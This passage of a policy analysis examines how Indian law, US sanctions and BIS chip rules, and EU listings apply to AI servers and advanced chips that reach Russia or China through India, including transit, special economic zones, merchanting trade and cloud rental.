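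To find out, someone would need to add up India's monthly exports to Russia under all 50 codes, before and after October 2024. Nobody seems to have published these totals, although the trade ministry's database breaks exports down by product and country.

The result would need careful interpretation because one company, Shreya, could dominate it. Bloomberg valued Shreya's servers at $300 million. Innovio, Futrevo, TSMD and Mask Trans, the four Indian companies for which the American departments seem to have given individual figures, together supplied about $7 million of goods, less than a fortieth as much. If Shreya ran out of orders in August 2024, Indian exports of high-priority goods would have fallen sharply before the United States sanctioned anyone.

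### The foreign ministry's reply

Randhir Jaiswal, the foreign ministry's spokesman, responded on 2 November 2024 that the companies had not violated Indian laws. He pointed to India's "robust" framework for controlling strategic trade and its membership of three of the four export control regimes. He added that the ministry was in touch with the American authorities "to clarify issues" and was working to inform Indian companies about new measures that could affect them.

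India's reply did not really address the American case, because the Treasury had not accused the companies of breaking Indian law and did not need to. In December, Indian officials added that the companies had not violated the multilateral regimes. This is true but means little, because the regimes do not bind companies.

The Wire noted that Jaiswal did not repeat India's usual objection to unilateral sanctions. The ministry has been more forceful about oil. It repeated the objection when the EU sanctioned the Gujarat refinery, and complained of double standards when Britain sanctioned the refinery's owner, Nayara Energy, later in 2025. Oil is a far larger interest. The British government said Nayara had imported more than $5 billion of Russian crude in 2024. New Delhi may also have found a drug company's AI servers harder to defend in public than fuel, though the ministry gave no reason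 for the difference.

The sanctioned companies got little from the December meeting. Some attended and explained their positions, but the American officials told them to use the formal procedure for removal from the list. Conventus Law describes that procedure as long, with no strict timetable. The Indian government's view that a company has done nothing wrong is not enough to remove it from the list.

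### European listings

The EU has used two main kinds of restriction against Indian companies. The milder applies to a list of companies that the EU says support Russia's military industry. EU exporters face tighter limits on selling them dual-use goods and advanced technology, but the EU does not freeze their assets. One of the 32 additions to the list in December 2024 was an Indian company, according to EU Reporter's *EU adopts 15th sanctions package against Russia for its continued illegal war* (2024).

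In October 2025 the EU added three more Indian firms to its sanctions list, out of 45 newly listed companies: Aerotrust Aviation, Ascend Aviation India and Shree Enterprises. The Council of the EU accused the newly listed companies of helping Russia get around export restrictions on goods such as machine tools, microelectronics and drones, according to Odisha Bytes' *EU Imposes Sanctions On 3 Indian Firms*. The United States had sanctioned Ascend almost a year earlier.

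The EU listed two more Indian companies in July 2026. They were among 27 additions outside Russia in that round, 14 of them in China, according to the European Commission. Milwaukee Sun's *EU targets Indian entities of Russian banks*, a repost from the Russian state outlet RT, names the two Indian companies as Falcon Toolings, and Zepto Microwave and Chip Devices Assembly.

The other restriction is an asset freeze, which also bars EU companies from supplying money or goods to the target. The EU imposed one on Nayara's Indian refinery in July 2025, as ThePrint's *In 18th sanctions package against Russia, EU targets Rosneft’s India refinery* reported. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of Nayara.

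In July 2026 the EU also banned EU companies from dealing with four banks in Mongolia, Kyrgyzstan and India over their involvement in sanctions circumvention, according to Arendt's *EU adopts 21st package of restrictive measures against Russia*. RT identified the Indian banks as the local entities of two big Russian banks, Sberbank and VTB.

The most recent European measures affect Indian exporters mostly through their Russian customers. EEAS's *EU adopts its largest-ever package of sanctions listings* announced almost 1,600 new names from Russia's military industry and its supply chains. Euromaidan Press' *Europe deepens trade with India while Western parts keep reaching Russia's weapons* (2026) had reported that the plan would increase the number of entities under EU sanctions by half. On 25 November the EU restricted trade with another 15 entities, all Russian, according to the Council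 of the EU's *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026). An Indian company that screened its Russian buyers in the summer would need to screen them again.

### How foreign sanctions reach Indian companies

Western sanctions probably affect Indian firms most powerfully through banks. If the US Treasury sanctions a server reseller in Mumbai that holds every Indian licence it needs, Indian law does not require the reseller's bank to close its rupee account. But a dollar payment to the reseller from a customer in Dubai would normally pass through a bank in New York, which would have to block it.

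The United States can also sanction foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's military industry. In June 2024, the Treasury extended its definition of that industry to everyone it had sanctioned under Executive Order 14024, as it announced in *As Russia Completes Transition to a Full War Economy*. It later used the same order against the 15 Indian companies. An Indian bank that keeps handling large payments for one of them could lose access to dollars, which is worth far more to it than any one customer.

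Sanctions and export controls also restrict a company's supplies. Americans may not deal with a company under Treasury sanctions unless they have a licence or an exemption such as the one for Shreya's medicines. A company on the BIS Entity List can still use American banks, but its suppliers need a licence for the American goods that its entry covers, often all those under US export rules. A business that resells Dell servers with Nvidia chips would lose most of its products under either measure, while a company that makes roller bearings from Indian steel for Russian customers would be affected much less.

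Other companies may become cautious. In *OFAC Casts Wide Net with Sanctions Against Russia-Linked Indian Targets*, Dalling, Bhabha and colleagues (2024) expected Indian companies to face slower bank processing and more requests for certificates from American suppliers. These lawyers, who advise on sanctions, made the forecast three weeks after the sanctions, and confirming it would require payment data or a survey of exporters.

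The Indian government does not recognise the sanctions as law, but it helps make sure that Indian companies know about them and at least behaves as if the pressure is real. On 14 January 2025, four days after the United States announced new sanctions on Russian oil, the American embassy gave India's Ministry of External Affairs information about them, according to the ministry's parliamentary answer *Impact of US Sanctions on Russia's Oil Sector on India* (2025). In another answer, the ministry told MPs that the government was briefing the relevant agencies on provisions that could affect Indian oil traders, oilfield service companies and insurers.

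That could matter if ignorance is the main problem, as people Bhandari consulted believed, but several of the American cases suggest that it isn't always. Lokesh's employees allegedly kept working with the procurement agent after he came under sanctions. AK Microtech, a Russian company under American sanctions, allegedly tried to evade them by buying equipment through Khushbu.

New companies can also take over the trade. Pointer Electronics was founded in March 2022, the month after the invasion, and had made more than 100 shipments to Russia by the time the United States sanctioned it. A small trader like this may have no American suppliers and may be able to take payment in rupees or roubles, so the threat of sanctions probably deters it less than it deters a large exporter. The EU's action against the Indian entities of Sberbank and VTB suggests that European officials see payments outside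 the dollar system as a gap in the sanctions. But both parent banks have been under American sanctions since 2022, and a European ban does not stop an Indian trader from keeping an account with either bank.

The further European listings in 2025 and 2026 may mean that Indian companies kept supplying Russia after October 2024, or that European investigators were catching up with older shipments.

There is even less evidence about AI servers. Shreya's known shipments ended two months before the United States sanctioned it, but in 2023 it had also dropped two customers ahead of sanctions and then found a new one. Customs data for the months after August 2024 would show whether Shreya, or anyone else, did so again.

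## Servers that enter India, cross it or are sold without touching it

Indian customs data would show another sale like Shreya's only if the servers left through an Indian port and somebody declared them. But a server may also stay in India permanently, enter a special economic zone, or be transferred between planes in Mumbai. A trader in Pune may also buy a server in Singapore and sell it in Moscow without bringing it into India. Different officials deal with each of these cases, and in the last case a bank makes the main check.

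### Import for use in India

Since November 2023, companies have needed an authorisation from the Directorate General of Foreign Trade (DGFT) to import servers, laptops, tablets and some other small computers under customs heading 8471. Shreya's servers were shipped under the same heading. Importers apply online through the Import Management System, which the DGFT's *Policy Circular No. 08/2025-26* (2025) renewed for 2026. A company can apply any number of times until 15 December, and every authorisation expires on 31 December 2026.

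The government gave security as its reason for monitoring imports, and also wanted to measure India's dependence on them and encourage local manufacturing, according to Informist's *Govt extends monitoring of laptops, server imports till December 2026* (2025). India Seatrade News adds that the government wanted to rely less on China. It originally planned to restrict imports, but settled for monitoring them after a backlash from the United States. None of these aims concerns where a server goes after it reaches India.

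Each authorisation states the quantity and value of the goods, so the DGFT can follow imports as they happen. The system was already running when 1,407 Dell servers of the same model that Shreya exported arrived from Malaysia between March and August 2024. Unless an exemption applied, the DGFT, which is also responsible for most dual-use export licences, authorised those imports and had their quantity and value on file. Its records may not have mentioned Shreya, because the import documents named Dell's Indian subsidiary.

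The restriction as first announced in August 2023 had several exemptions. The most important one for servers allows up to 20 machines per consignment for research, testing, product development, or repair and re-export. The importer may not sell these machines, and must destroy or re-export them afterwards. Twenty servers with eight chips each hold 160 chips. The list of restricted goods consists of complete machines, so a company that imports chips or chip-carrying boards to build servers in India does not seem to need an authorisation under it.

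The 2026 circular sets no condition on resale or re-export, so an importer can sell a server to another Indian company the next day without telling the DGFT. A listed server needs a SCOMET licence to leave India, but that requirement is separate from the import system. A server with eight of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which is probably not on the list, could enter India with an import authorisation and leave without an export licence.

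By early December 2026 the government did not seem to have announced its plans for 2027. This timing is not unusual, since it issued the circular for 2025 on 11 December 2024 and the one for 2026 on 17 December 2025. If it issued no circular for 2027, the restriction would presumably remain, because it is based on notifications from 2023, but importers would have no authorisation valid after 2026.

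### Special economic zones

A special economic zone is an area of India where companies operate under separate customs and tax rules, mainly to produce for export. According to the Directorate General of Foreign Trade's 2026 handbook, a supplier elsewhere in India does not need a SCOMET licence to deliver a server into a zone, even though Indian law treats such a delivery as an export for some purposes. A company in the zone does need a licence to send the server to another country. The same rules apply to export-oriented units, which are businesses with similar privileges outside the zones.

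If the Pune reseller sells its H100 server to a company in a zone near Chennai, neither has to apply for anything. The Chennai company becomes the exporter, and has to produce the end-user certificates, if it then sells the server to the haulage company in Moscow.

The Development Commissioner, who is in charge of a zone, reports to the DGFT once a year on SCOMET items supplied to the zone from the rest of India. The DGFT could therefore be unaware of a server that enters at the start of the reporting year for twelve months or more. This delay hardly matters if the zone company applies for a licence, because the DGFT then learns about the server before it leaves. If the company does not apply, the annual report would show only that the server had entered the zone.

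The annual report does not cover servers that a zone company imports directly from Malaysia, because they are not supplies from the rest of India. The zone's customs records should still include them, and an exporter in a zone has to declare the value of its exports to the Development Commissioner. But that declaration is a check on payment and does not show whether the goods needed a licence.

### Transit and transhipment

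Suppose a cargo plane carrying a server with eight H100s from Kuala Lumpur to Moscow refuels in Mumbai. The server never leaves the plane, and no Indian company has bought it. Whether Indian export controls apply depends first on definitions in the WMD Act (Parliament of India, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction and Their Delivery Systems*, 2005).

Under the Act, goods are in transit if they arrive in India and leave on the same vehicle without being unloaded. Transhipment means unloading the goods and putting them on the same or another vehicle to leave India, under a single transport document that covers the journey from one foreign place to another and names no consignee in India. If the document names an Indian consignee, the goods are an import, and sending them on is an ordinary export. Shreya's servers appear to have been imported and then exported in this way.

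The definition of transit covers goods that arrive "by land, air, or amphibious means of transportation". Read literally, this leaves out a container that stays aboard an ordinary ship calling at Mumbai. But the definition also makes an exception for foreign vessels that cross Indian waters without stopping or anchoring, which Parliament would not have needed if ships were never covered. The definition of transhipment is clearer because it expressly includes goods that travel under a bill of lading, the usual document for sea freight.

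The WMD Act forbids anyone to bring "items" in transit or tranship them except as the law allows. This rule alone would not cover most AI servers, because it applies only to items the government has notified in connection with weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them.

India's *Foreign Trade (Development and Regulation) Amendment Act, 2010* extended the rules on transit, transhipment and brokering to "specified goods". These include goods that the government restricts because they are relevant to India's national security or foreign policy. A server on the SCOMET list is probably covered, because the SCOMET controls are based on the chapter that the Act added.

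A carrier facing prosecution could dispute this. The definition of specified goods is one very long sentence that refers, near its end, to treaties and arrangements "relating to weapons of mass destruction", and the carrier could argue that those words limit the whole definition. They read more naturally as describing only the treaties and arrangements. The statement of reasons attached to the 2010 Bill also supports the wider reading, since it called for tighter control of dual-use goods and related technologies.

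Indian law most likely covers an H100 server that only passes through Mumbai, but what the carrier has to do is much less clear. The DGFT's handbook sets out the requirements for ten kinds of SCOMET transaction, from first exports to trade fairs, and transit and transhipment are not among them. An airline that consulted the handbook would not learn whether it needed permission or how to apply, though the process might be in other rules or in instructions to customs officers.

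Customs officers are the only officials likely to see the goods. Under the Customs Act 1962, they can let cargo through without duty if the carrier's arrival manifest marks it as in transit or for transhipment. Transhipment also requires a separate bill. These documents describe the cargo and give its destination, but they do not include an end-user certificate.

The papers are also the main remaining record, because trade statistics normally leave out goods in transit. Such goods would probably not appear in the kind of data Bloomberg used to find Shreya's exports.

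Although there is no clear procedure, anyone who unlawfully tranships a specified item faces six months to five years in prison and a fine, and one to seven years for a repeat offence. Managers in charge of the company at the time are also liable unless they prove that they did not know of the offence or that they took all due care to prevent it. However, courts can take up a case under the 2010 chapter only with the central government's approval.

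Servers that are not on the SCOMET list seem to pass through India freely. The 2010 chapter's own catch-all control applies only to exports, and only when the exporter knows that the goods are for weapons of mass destruction or missiles to deliver them. It would not cover eight A100s transferred between planes in Mumbai on their way to a maker of military drones.

### Buying and selling abroad

In merchanting trade, a company in India buys goods in one foreign country and sells them in another without bringing them into India. The Pune reseller might buy a server from a dealer in Singapore, sell it to the haulage company, and have the dealer ship it straight to Moscow. Indian customs officers would not see the server because it would never pass through an Indian port.

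Foreign Trade Policy 2023 allows merchanting trade, even in goods that companies cannot freely export from India, but excludes anything on the SCOMET list, so H100 servers cannot be traded this way. An Indian reseller can apply for a licence to ship an H100 server from India to Moscow, but apparently has no licence to apply for if it wants to sell the same server from Singapore to a hospital in Zurich.

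In practice, the exclusion works mainly through the payment rules. The Reserve Bank of India's *Foreign Exchange Management (Export and Import of Goods and Services) Regulations, 2026*, which took effect on 1 October, require merchanting trade to follow the Foreign Trade Policy. The reseller must give its bank documents showing that the trade is genuine, and the bank may not process payments in either direction until it is satisfied. The bank then records both payments in the central bank's monitoring systems and follows up if one is missing.

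The new regulations are looser than the old ones in some respects. They drop a rule that the whole trade had to finish within nine months, as Business Standard's *New Fema trade rules* (2026) explains. The remaining limit is six months between the payment to the seller and the payment from the buyer, in either order, and the bank can extend it. The bank can also let someone other than the buyer pay, or let the reseller pay someone other than the seller, if it accepts the reasons. This makes servers harder to trace, because the name on the payment may no longer be that of the company receiving the goods.

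Banks now carry most of the responsibility. They write their own procedures for approving these trades. The Reserve Bank of India's *Export and Import of Goods and Services* (2026), a set of directions to banks, requires them to ensure strict compliance with the Foreign Trade Policy and to report doubtful transactions to the Directorate of Enforcement, which investigates foreign exchange offences. The penalty for such an offence can reach three times the sum involved. Shreya's customers paid an average of $260,000 per server, so the maximum penalty for one server at that price would be $780,000.

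A bank probably would not often notice the sale of a forbidden server. Under the regulations, banks check whether a transaction is genuine, which is the right test for catching companies that invent trades to move money abroad. But a sale of an H100 server to Moscow can be genuine and still be forbidden by the policy. To see this, a bank employee would have to recognise a SCOMET item from the paperwork alone.

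The reseller might also break the law on brokering. Under the WMD Act, a person resident in India may not, for payment, "knowingly facilitate" a transaction that the Act prohibits or regulates. The 2010 amendment also applies this rule to specified goods. Carriers, couriers, banks and telecommunications companies do not commit the offence if they provide their services unknowingly. The prison terms are the same as for unlawful transhipment.

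It is unclear whether the Act regulates a sale from Singapore to Moscow. The sale is not an export, because the 1992 Act defines exporting goods as taking them out of India. It is not transit or transhipment either. The Act also regulates "re-transfer", which means passing goods on to another country after India has exported them. That would cover a server sent from Pune to Dubai and then to Moscow, but not this one, which was never in India.

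A prosecutor would have to rely on the word "transfer", which the Act uses without defining. The reseller's lawyers would have a good reply, because the Act explicitly covers transfers of technology between two foreign places if an Indian citizen or resident controls the transfer, but has no such clause for goods. That suggests Parliament did not mean to cover transfers of goods between foreign places. The lawyers could add that a broker brings other people together, while the reseller was buying and selling for itself. The prosecutor could answer that a ban on brokering specified goods would achieve little if it covered only sales from India, for which the exporter already needs a licence.

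No court seems to have settled the matter for a product like an AI server. Until one does, the government has a firmer basis for acting against such a sale under the payment rules than under the brokering rule. The payment rules do not help with an A100 server, which the reseller could probably sell from Singapore to Moscow without breaking Indian law if no UN sanctions apply to the buyer.

### Renting computing power to foreign customers

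A data centre in Mumbai that rents time on its H100 servers to a company in Moscow is exporting a service under Indian law. The 2010 amendment counts supplying services from India into another country as an export, and its definition of services is broad enough to cover anything offered to potential users. But not every export needs a licence. The SCOMET list has no entry for computing time, and the servers stay in Mumbai.

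The data centre therefore most likely needs no SCOMET licence, however powerful its chips are. The DGFT's handbook mentions cloud computing only once, in a checklist for companies reviewing their own compliance. The item covers how a company makes sure it follows the rules on intangible transfers of technology when it uses e-mail, cloud computing or an internal network that staff can reach from abroad. That seems to be about controlled designs or software that someone might download in another country. A Mumbai data centre would need a licence to give its Russian customer access to controlled files of that kind.

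The government has one way to argue that renting out the chips is itself controlled. Indian law defines technology as information, but an explanatory note in both Acts adds that technology described by its use "shall include services" used in developing or producing the goods concerned. The SCOMET list controls technology for developing missiles, among other things. If the Russian customer used the rented chips to design a missile, the government could say that the data centre had supplied a service used in developing the missile, and so had exported controlled technology.

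This reading would depend on what the customer did with the chips, so it would not cover a company training a chatbot or planning delivery routes. It is also strained, because the note seems better suited to engineers who give technical help than to a company that supplies electricity, cooling and processors and may not know what its customer is calculating. The DGFT does not appear to have adopted this reading.

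The trained AI model that the customer takes away might count as software or technology, but the data centre would need a licence to send it only if an entry on the SCOMET list covered it. Category 7 has no entry for AI models.

The government does get a record of the payments. Since October 2026 exporters of services other than software have had to declare the full value of what they sell abroad, as software exporters already did. A company has to file a declaration if the payment is more than 1 million rupees, or about $11,000; for smaller payments, the information it ordinarily gives its bank is enough. The regulations do not require the data centre to report which chips the customer used or for what purpose, so an official could learn that a Russian company had paid a Mumbai data centre $2 million but not whether the customer had trained a large model or stored photographs.

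The rules could differ if the foreign customer were in India. The WMD Act lets the government name items that nobody may sell, supply or transfer to foreigners or foreign entities operating in the country. If it named AI servers, a data centre could commit an offence by handing a few to a Russian company's Mumbai office. The government does not seem to have named them. The fine for a first offence would be 300,000 to 2 million rupees (roughly $3,300 to $22,000), which is less than a tenth of the price of one server.

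The United States has required licences for some remote use of advanced chips since November 2026. India could control such use without a new Act of Parliament, because the 1992 Act already allows the government to restrict "specified services" on grounds of national security or foreign policy. The government would have to decide which customers and how much computing power to cover, and data centres would need to learn much more about their customers than the payment rules now require.

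## American chip rules as they apply to India

A data centre in Mumbai that rents H100 servers to a company in Moscow probably needs no Indian licence, but since 19 November 2026 it may need an American one. The rule behind this change also made it harder to send AI chips to five other countries. India is not one of them, so companies can still ship H100s there without an American licence unless the buyer, its parent company or the planned use makes one necessary.

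### India's status from 2018 to 2025

BIS sorts countries into groups, which largely determine which American goods need a licence to go there. In August 2018 BIS moved India into Country Group A:5, made up mostly of close American allies. Exporters can send these countries many controlled goods under a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, with a signed statement from the buyer instead of an individual licence. The group's other members generally belonged to all four export control regimes. India was admitted without being a member of one of them, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the decision was partly a political favour.

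BIS does not allow exporters to use this exception for the most advanced AI chips, but those chips need no licence to go to India anyway. The October 2023 rule required licences for exports to three groups of countries: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile concerns) and D:5 (American arms embargoes). India is in none of them. Dell therefore apparently needed no American licence to send 1,407 AI servers from Malaysia to India in 2024.

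The Biden administration tried to change this in its last week. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and then exempted favoured countries. It also added a control on the weights of some advanced AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost without limit. India fell into a large middle group, despite its 2018 status, and faced several limits:

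- Companies without special approval could together import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million into India from 2025 to 2027. That is about 49,900 H100s.
- Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the total.
- Large American cloud companies could build outside the total if they got a general approval, but could put no more than 7 percent of their computing power in any one middle-group country.

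The H100s in Shreya's 998 documented servers would have used up 16 percent of India's three-year total. The limits were tight for a country that hoped to build its own AI industry, though exceptions loosened them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes the rules' aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries willing to accept security conditions.

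The limits never applied in practice. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days before that deadline the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce it. BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026. For the eighteen months in between, the published regulations still required a licence to send an H100 to India, and exporters relied on the administration's promise not to enforce that requirement.

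This caused some confusion about the older licence requirement, from November 2023, for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different section of the regulations, and BIS then received questions about whether it was still in force (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that it was. A supplier that sold H100s to a Chinese company's Mumbai subsidiary in the meantime, thinking the requirement had lapsed, may have broken American law.

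When BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also published guidance on signs that a buyer might divert chips. It told suppliers to look at when a customer was founded, who owned it, and whether its data centre had enough power and cooling to run its order. Shreya, a maker of generic medicines, would have done badly on these checks, since there is no public evidence that it had a data centre for a thousand AI servers. The guidance is not law, but a supplier that overlooks an obvious warning sign will find it harder to claim that it lacked "knowledge" of where the goods were going.

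In a second document issued that day, BIS warned that a company renting out computing power might need a licence if it knew that a customer from an arms-embargoed country would use its chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Data centres could usually say that they did not know what their customers were training. The 2026 rule largely removes that defence, because it depends mainly on who the customer is and how much computing power the customer gets.

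### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means it took effect before the public could comment. BIS issued it on 16 November, and it came into force three days later. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) described the rule in its press release as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so Indian officials who want changes may have to persuade those two bodies as well as the Commerce Department.

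One part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS cites an "unacceptable risk of diversion". Ryan Fedasiuk, the think-tank researcher, said the four Asian countries had acted as transshipment networks, according to Hindustan Times. The requirement does not apply if the company receiving the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company cannot.

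Because India is not on the list, an Indian cloud company with no American parent can buy H100s for a data centre in Chennai without the American licence it would need for the same purchase in Singapore. This benefit does not extend to exports from India, so the Pune reseller would need an American licence as well as the Indian one to sell its H100 server to a Malaysian bank.

The other part applies everywhere, including India. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from Macau or the D:5 countries access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The D:5 group includes China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and Myanmar.

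BIS previously took nearly the opposite view. It concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule partly keeps that view, since it formally still controls the movement of the chips, but it makes the data centre's customers part of the test.

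"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million. One H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so a data centre passes the threshold at 759 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. With the newer B200, it takes 334 chips, or 42 servers. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. That is true of those built to train large models, but a customer that uses AI only to answer its own clients' questions could stay well below that level.

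BIS adds together the total processing performance of linked data centres, meaning those that share resources and work as one. Suppose a Chinese-owned company rents 400 H100s in Mumbai and another 400 in Hyderabad from the same operator. Neither site reaches the threshold alone. If the two are linked, their combined total processing performance is about 12.7 million, and the operator needs a licence.

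BIS will decide licence applications case by case, with no stated presumption of refusal. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. A Chinese retailer could rent a thousand H100s in India to rank its products, but it would need a licence to train a chatbot on the same chips. The operator cannot easily tell from outside which of these the customer is doing, so it would have to rely partly on the customer's word.

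The rule also changes the tests that chip factories must apply before they can treat a chip as uncontrolled. Designers based in places that need a licence for AI chips now have fewer ways to pass. India's large chip-design industry also seems to escape these changes, except for designers with a parent company in one of the affected countries.

India's exemption may not last, because the Secretary of Commerce can add any country to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. Possible penalties include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower status in the American control system. India could therefore lose its licence-free access to chips and its place in Group A:5.

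The two governments could disagree about what it means to "tolerate" evasion. If an Indian data centre rented 2,000 H100s to a Chinese laboratory without an American licence, it would probably not break Indian law, and Indian officials would have no obvious power to stop it. Washington could still call that tolerating evasion, and New Delhi could answer that it does not enforce other countries' rules. The same disagreement arose over Shreya, but this time BIS has said in advance that it may penalise the country as well as the company.

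### What an Indian data centre has to find out

BIS requires data centres to check their customers thoroughly and to find out whether anyone from Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls them, even through other companies. An operator in Mumbai with more than 759 H100s, or the equivalent, now has to answer several questions about each large customer:

- Where does the customer have its headquarters, and where does its ultimate parent have them?
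- Is the customer using the computing power itself, or reselling it to someone else?
- How much power does it have access to, counting linked data centres?
- If it comes from an affected country, is it running only a recommender system?

The second question may be the hardest, because the rule covers "direct or indirect access". It therefore applies if an Indian cloud reseller rents the servers and then rents them out to a laboratory in Beijing. The operator has a contract only with the reseller, which may not want to reveal its customers. A careful operator would require resellers by contract to disclose their customers, and would refuse large orders from those that did not agree.

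BIS has also not made it entirely clear how to count several small customers. If four unrelated Chinese-owned companies each rent 200 H100s in the same building, none is near the threshold, but together they have 800 chips and exceed it. BIS refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping computing power for customers from these countries separate from the rest, and sees how chips are added up toward the threshold as a key issue for public comments. Until BIS clarifies this, it is safer to count the customers' chips together.

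Whether a licence is required can also change after the servers arrive. The control applies when a data centre that once served only Indian customers begins to supply significant computing power to a Chinese-owned customer, even if the data centre's current owner had no part in the original import. Renting 1,000 H100s to an Indian start-up may not require a licence today, but it would if a company in Shenzhen bought the start-up next year. Operators therefore need to check again when a customer changes owner.

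The usual exemption for foreign-made goods with little American content does not apply to an Indian-built server with American chips. American export rules therefore cover it just as they cover a Dell server.

Operators that were already supplying significant computing power to customers from these countries have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". No public count exists of Indian data centres with such customers, and there may be few. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also makes "contestable" claims about whether some earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful. An Indian operator accused over a 2025 contract could cite BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions in its defence.

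BIS has no officers in Indian data centres, so it will probably get most of its information from suppliers. Nvidia, Dell and their distributors need to know who will use the chips, and they can demand written promises before selling. These checks and promises give the American rule much of its practical effect in India. A supplier or BIS might also ask to inspect the site, though an Indian operator may need the DGFT's permission to allow this.

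### Could trade move from South-East Asia to India?

The case for expecting this in India rests on the experience of the five countries, which were also outside the American licence requirement of 2023 and where Chinese demand grew. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) attributes part of the region's appeal to its professed neutrality between Washington and Beijing. India also trades with rival powers on its own terms, it can import the same chips without a licence, and a company in Mumbai has already sent about 8,000 of them to a country that the United States would not supply.

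Chinese demand for computing power in South-East Asia is large enough to matter. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, based on known owners and tenants. The share could be as high as 63 percent if every unknown tenant were Chinese, which is unlikely. Garcia Herrero also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China gets 23 percent of its computing power in 2026 by renting it abroad. About two-thirds of that rental demand goes to South-East Asia, so the region would supply roughly 15 percent of China's computing power.

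However, most of this demand is for rented computing power, where the argument for India is weak. The control on data centres applies worldwide, so a Chinese laboratory would gain nothing by moving from Malaysia to Mumbai, because its new data centre operator would still need an American licence. Garcia Herrero says it is unclear whether Chinese companies can find a replacement at all. Outside the region, Japan and Finland are mentioned as possibly affected, but India is not.

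Politics is another obstacle. India banned TikTok in 2020, after a deadly border clash with China. That year it also began requiring government approval for investment from countries that share a land border with it. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is the main link to China for the two biggest Chinese-linked data-centre operators in South-East Asia, which together own 35 percent of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators. ByteDance seems very unlikely to move that business to India.

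The argument is stronger for the chips. A trader buying H100s for secret resale to China can still have them delivered to India without an American licence, as was previously possible in Malaysia. Exporting them from India requires an Indian licence, whereas Malaysia did not require an export licence in 2024. But a trader willing to deceive BIS would presumably be willing to deceive Indian customs too. The protection therefore depends on whether customs officers recognise listed servers, which they had no special reason to look for until October 2025.

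Chips that can leave India without a licence, such as the A100, are a smaller worry than they seem. The A100's TPP is 68 percent below the H100's, and Garcia Herrero puts two Chinese chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, at 55 to 75 percent below the H100 on a benchmark. The two measures may not match exactly, but a Chinese buyer would have limited reason to smuggle a chip no better than one it can buy at home. The gap in India's list matters more for Russian buyers, because Russia makes nothing comparable.

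Some Chinese buyers may be able to get chips legally. Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security has considered applications to sell certain chips to China case by case. If it approves many of them, demand for diverted chips should fall. But Chinese companies will still want the most powerful chips, which the bureau is least likely to approve.

Legitimate investment is the activity most likely to move to India. A European or Gulf company choosing between the two countries now faces a licence application in Malaysia but usually not in India. American companies have less reason to switch because they are exempt in the five countries, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all announced large data-centre investments in India by the end of 2025. Having more chips in India would give resellers more to buy and make an unusual order harder for officials to notice, though it would not in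 itself be diversion.

None of this will be visible quickly, because the rule had been in force for little more than two weeks by early December 2026 and data centres take years to build. Garcia Herrero suggests watching rental prices for AI chips, Malaysia's imports of servers and American licence decisions. For India, the DGFT's import authorisations would be more useful, since they record the quantity and value of imported servers. The clearest warning would be a sharp rise in imports by companies with no data centre of their own. The rule may also change, because the United States and China are negotiating before their trade truce ends on 10 January.

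Malaysia's reaction may affect India's position. On 24 November, CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that Malaysia was telling data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on an American blacklist, including Megaspeed of Singapore. India has never gone that far; its foreign ministry informs companies about foreign restrictions but does not tell them to comply. If the other countries follow Malaysia and India does not, blacklisted companies will have more reason to try India, and Washington will have more reason to add India to its list.

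### What the two governments have agreed

Since early 2025, India and the United States have issued three statements that touch on AI chips. All three encourage the trade in general terms, but none exempts India from an American rule or commits India to enforce one.

The first came from a meeting between President Trump and Prime Minister Modi on 13 February 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was still due to take effect. Their joint statement launched TRUST ("Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology"). The leaders promised a plan by the end of the year to finance, build and power "large-scale U.S.-origin AI infrastructure in India". They also committed their governments to "redouble efforts to address export controls" and reduce barriers to technology transfer, while protecting the technology.

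India could read the statement's wording on export controls as a promise of easier access to chips, and the United States could read it as a promise of better protection, because the statement specifies neither a number of chips nor a standard of protection. Three months later, Washington dropped the limits on India along with those on every other country in the middle group, so TRUST probably had little to do with the decision.

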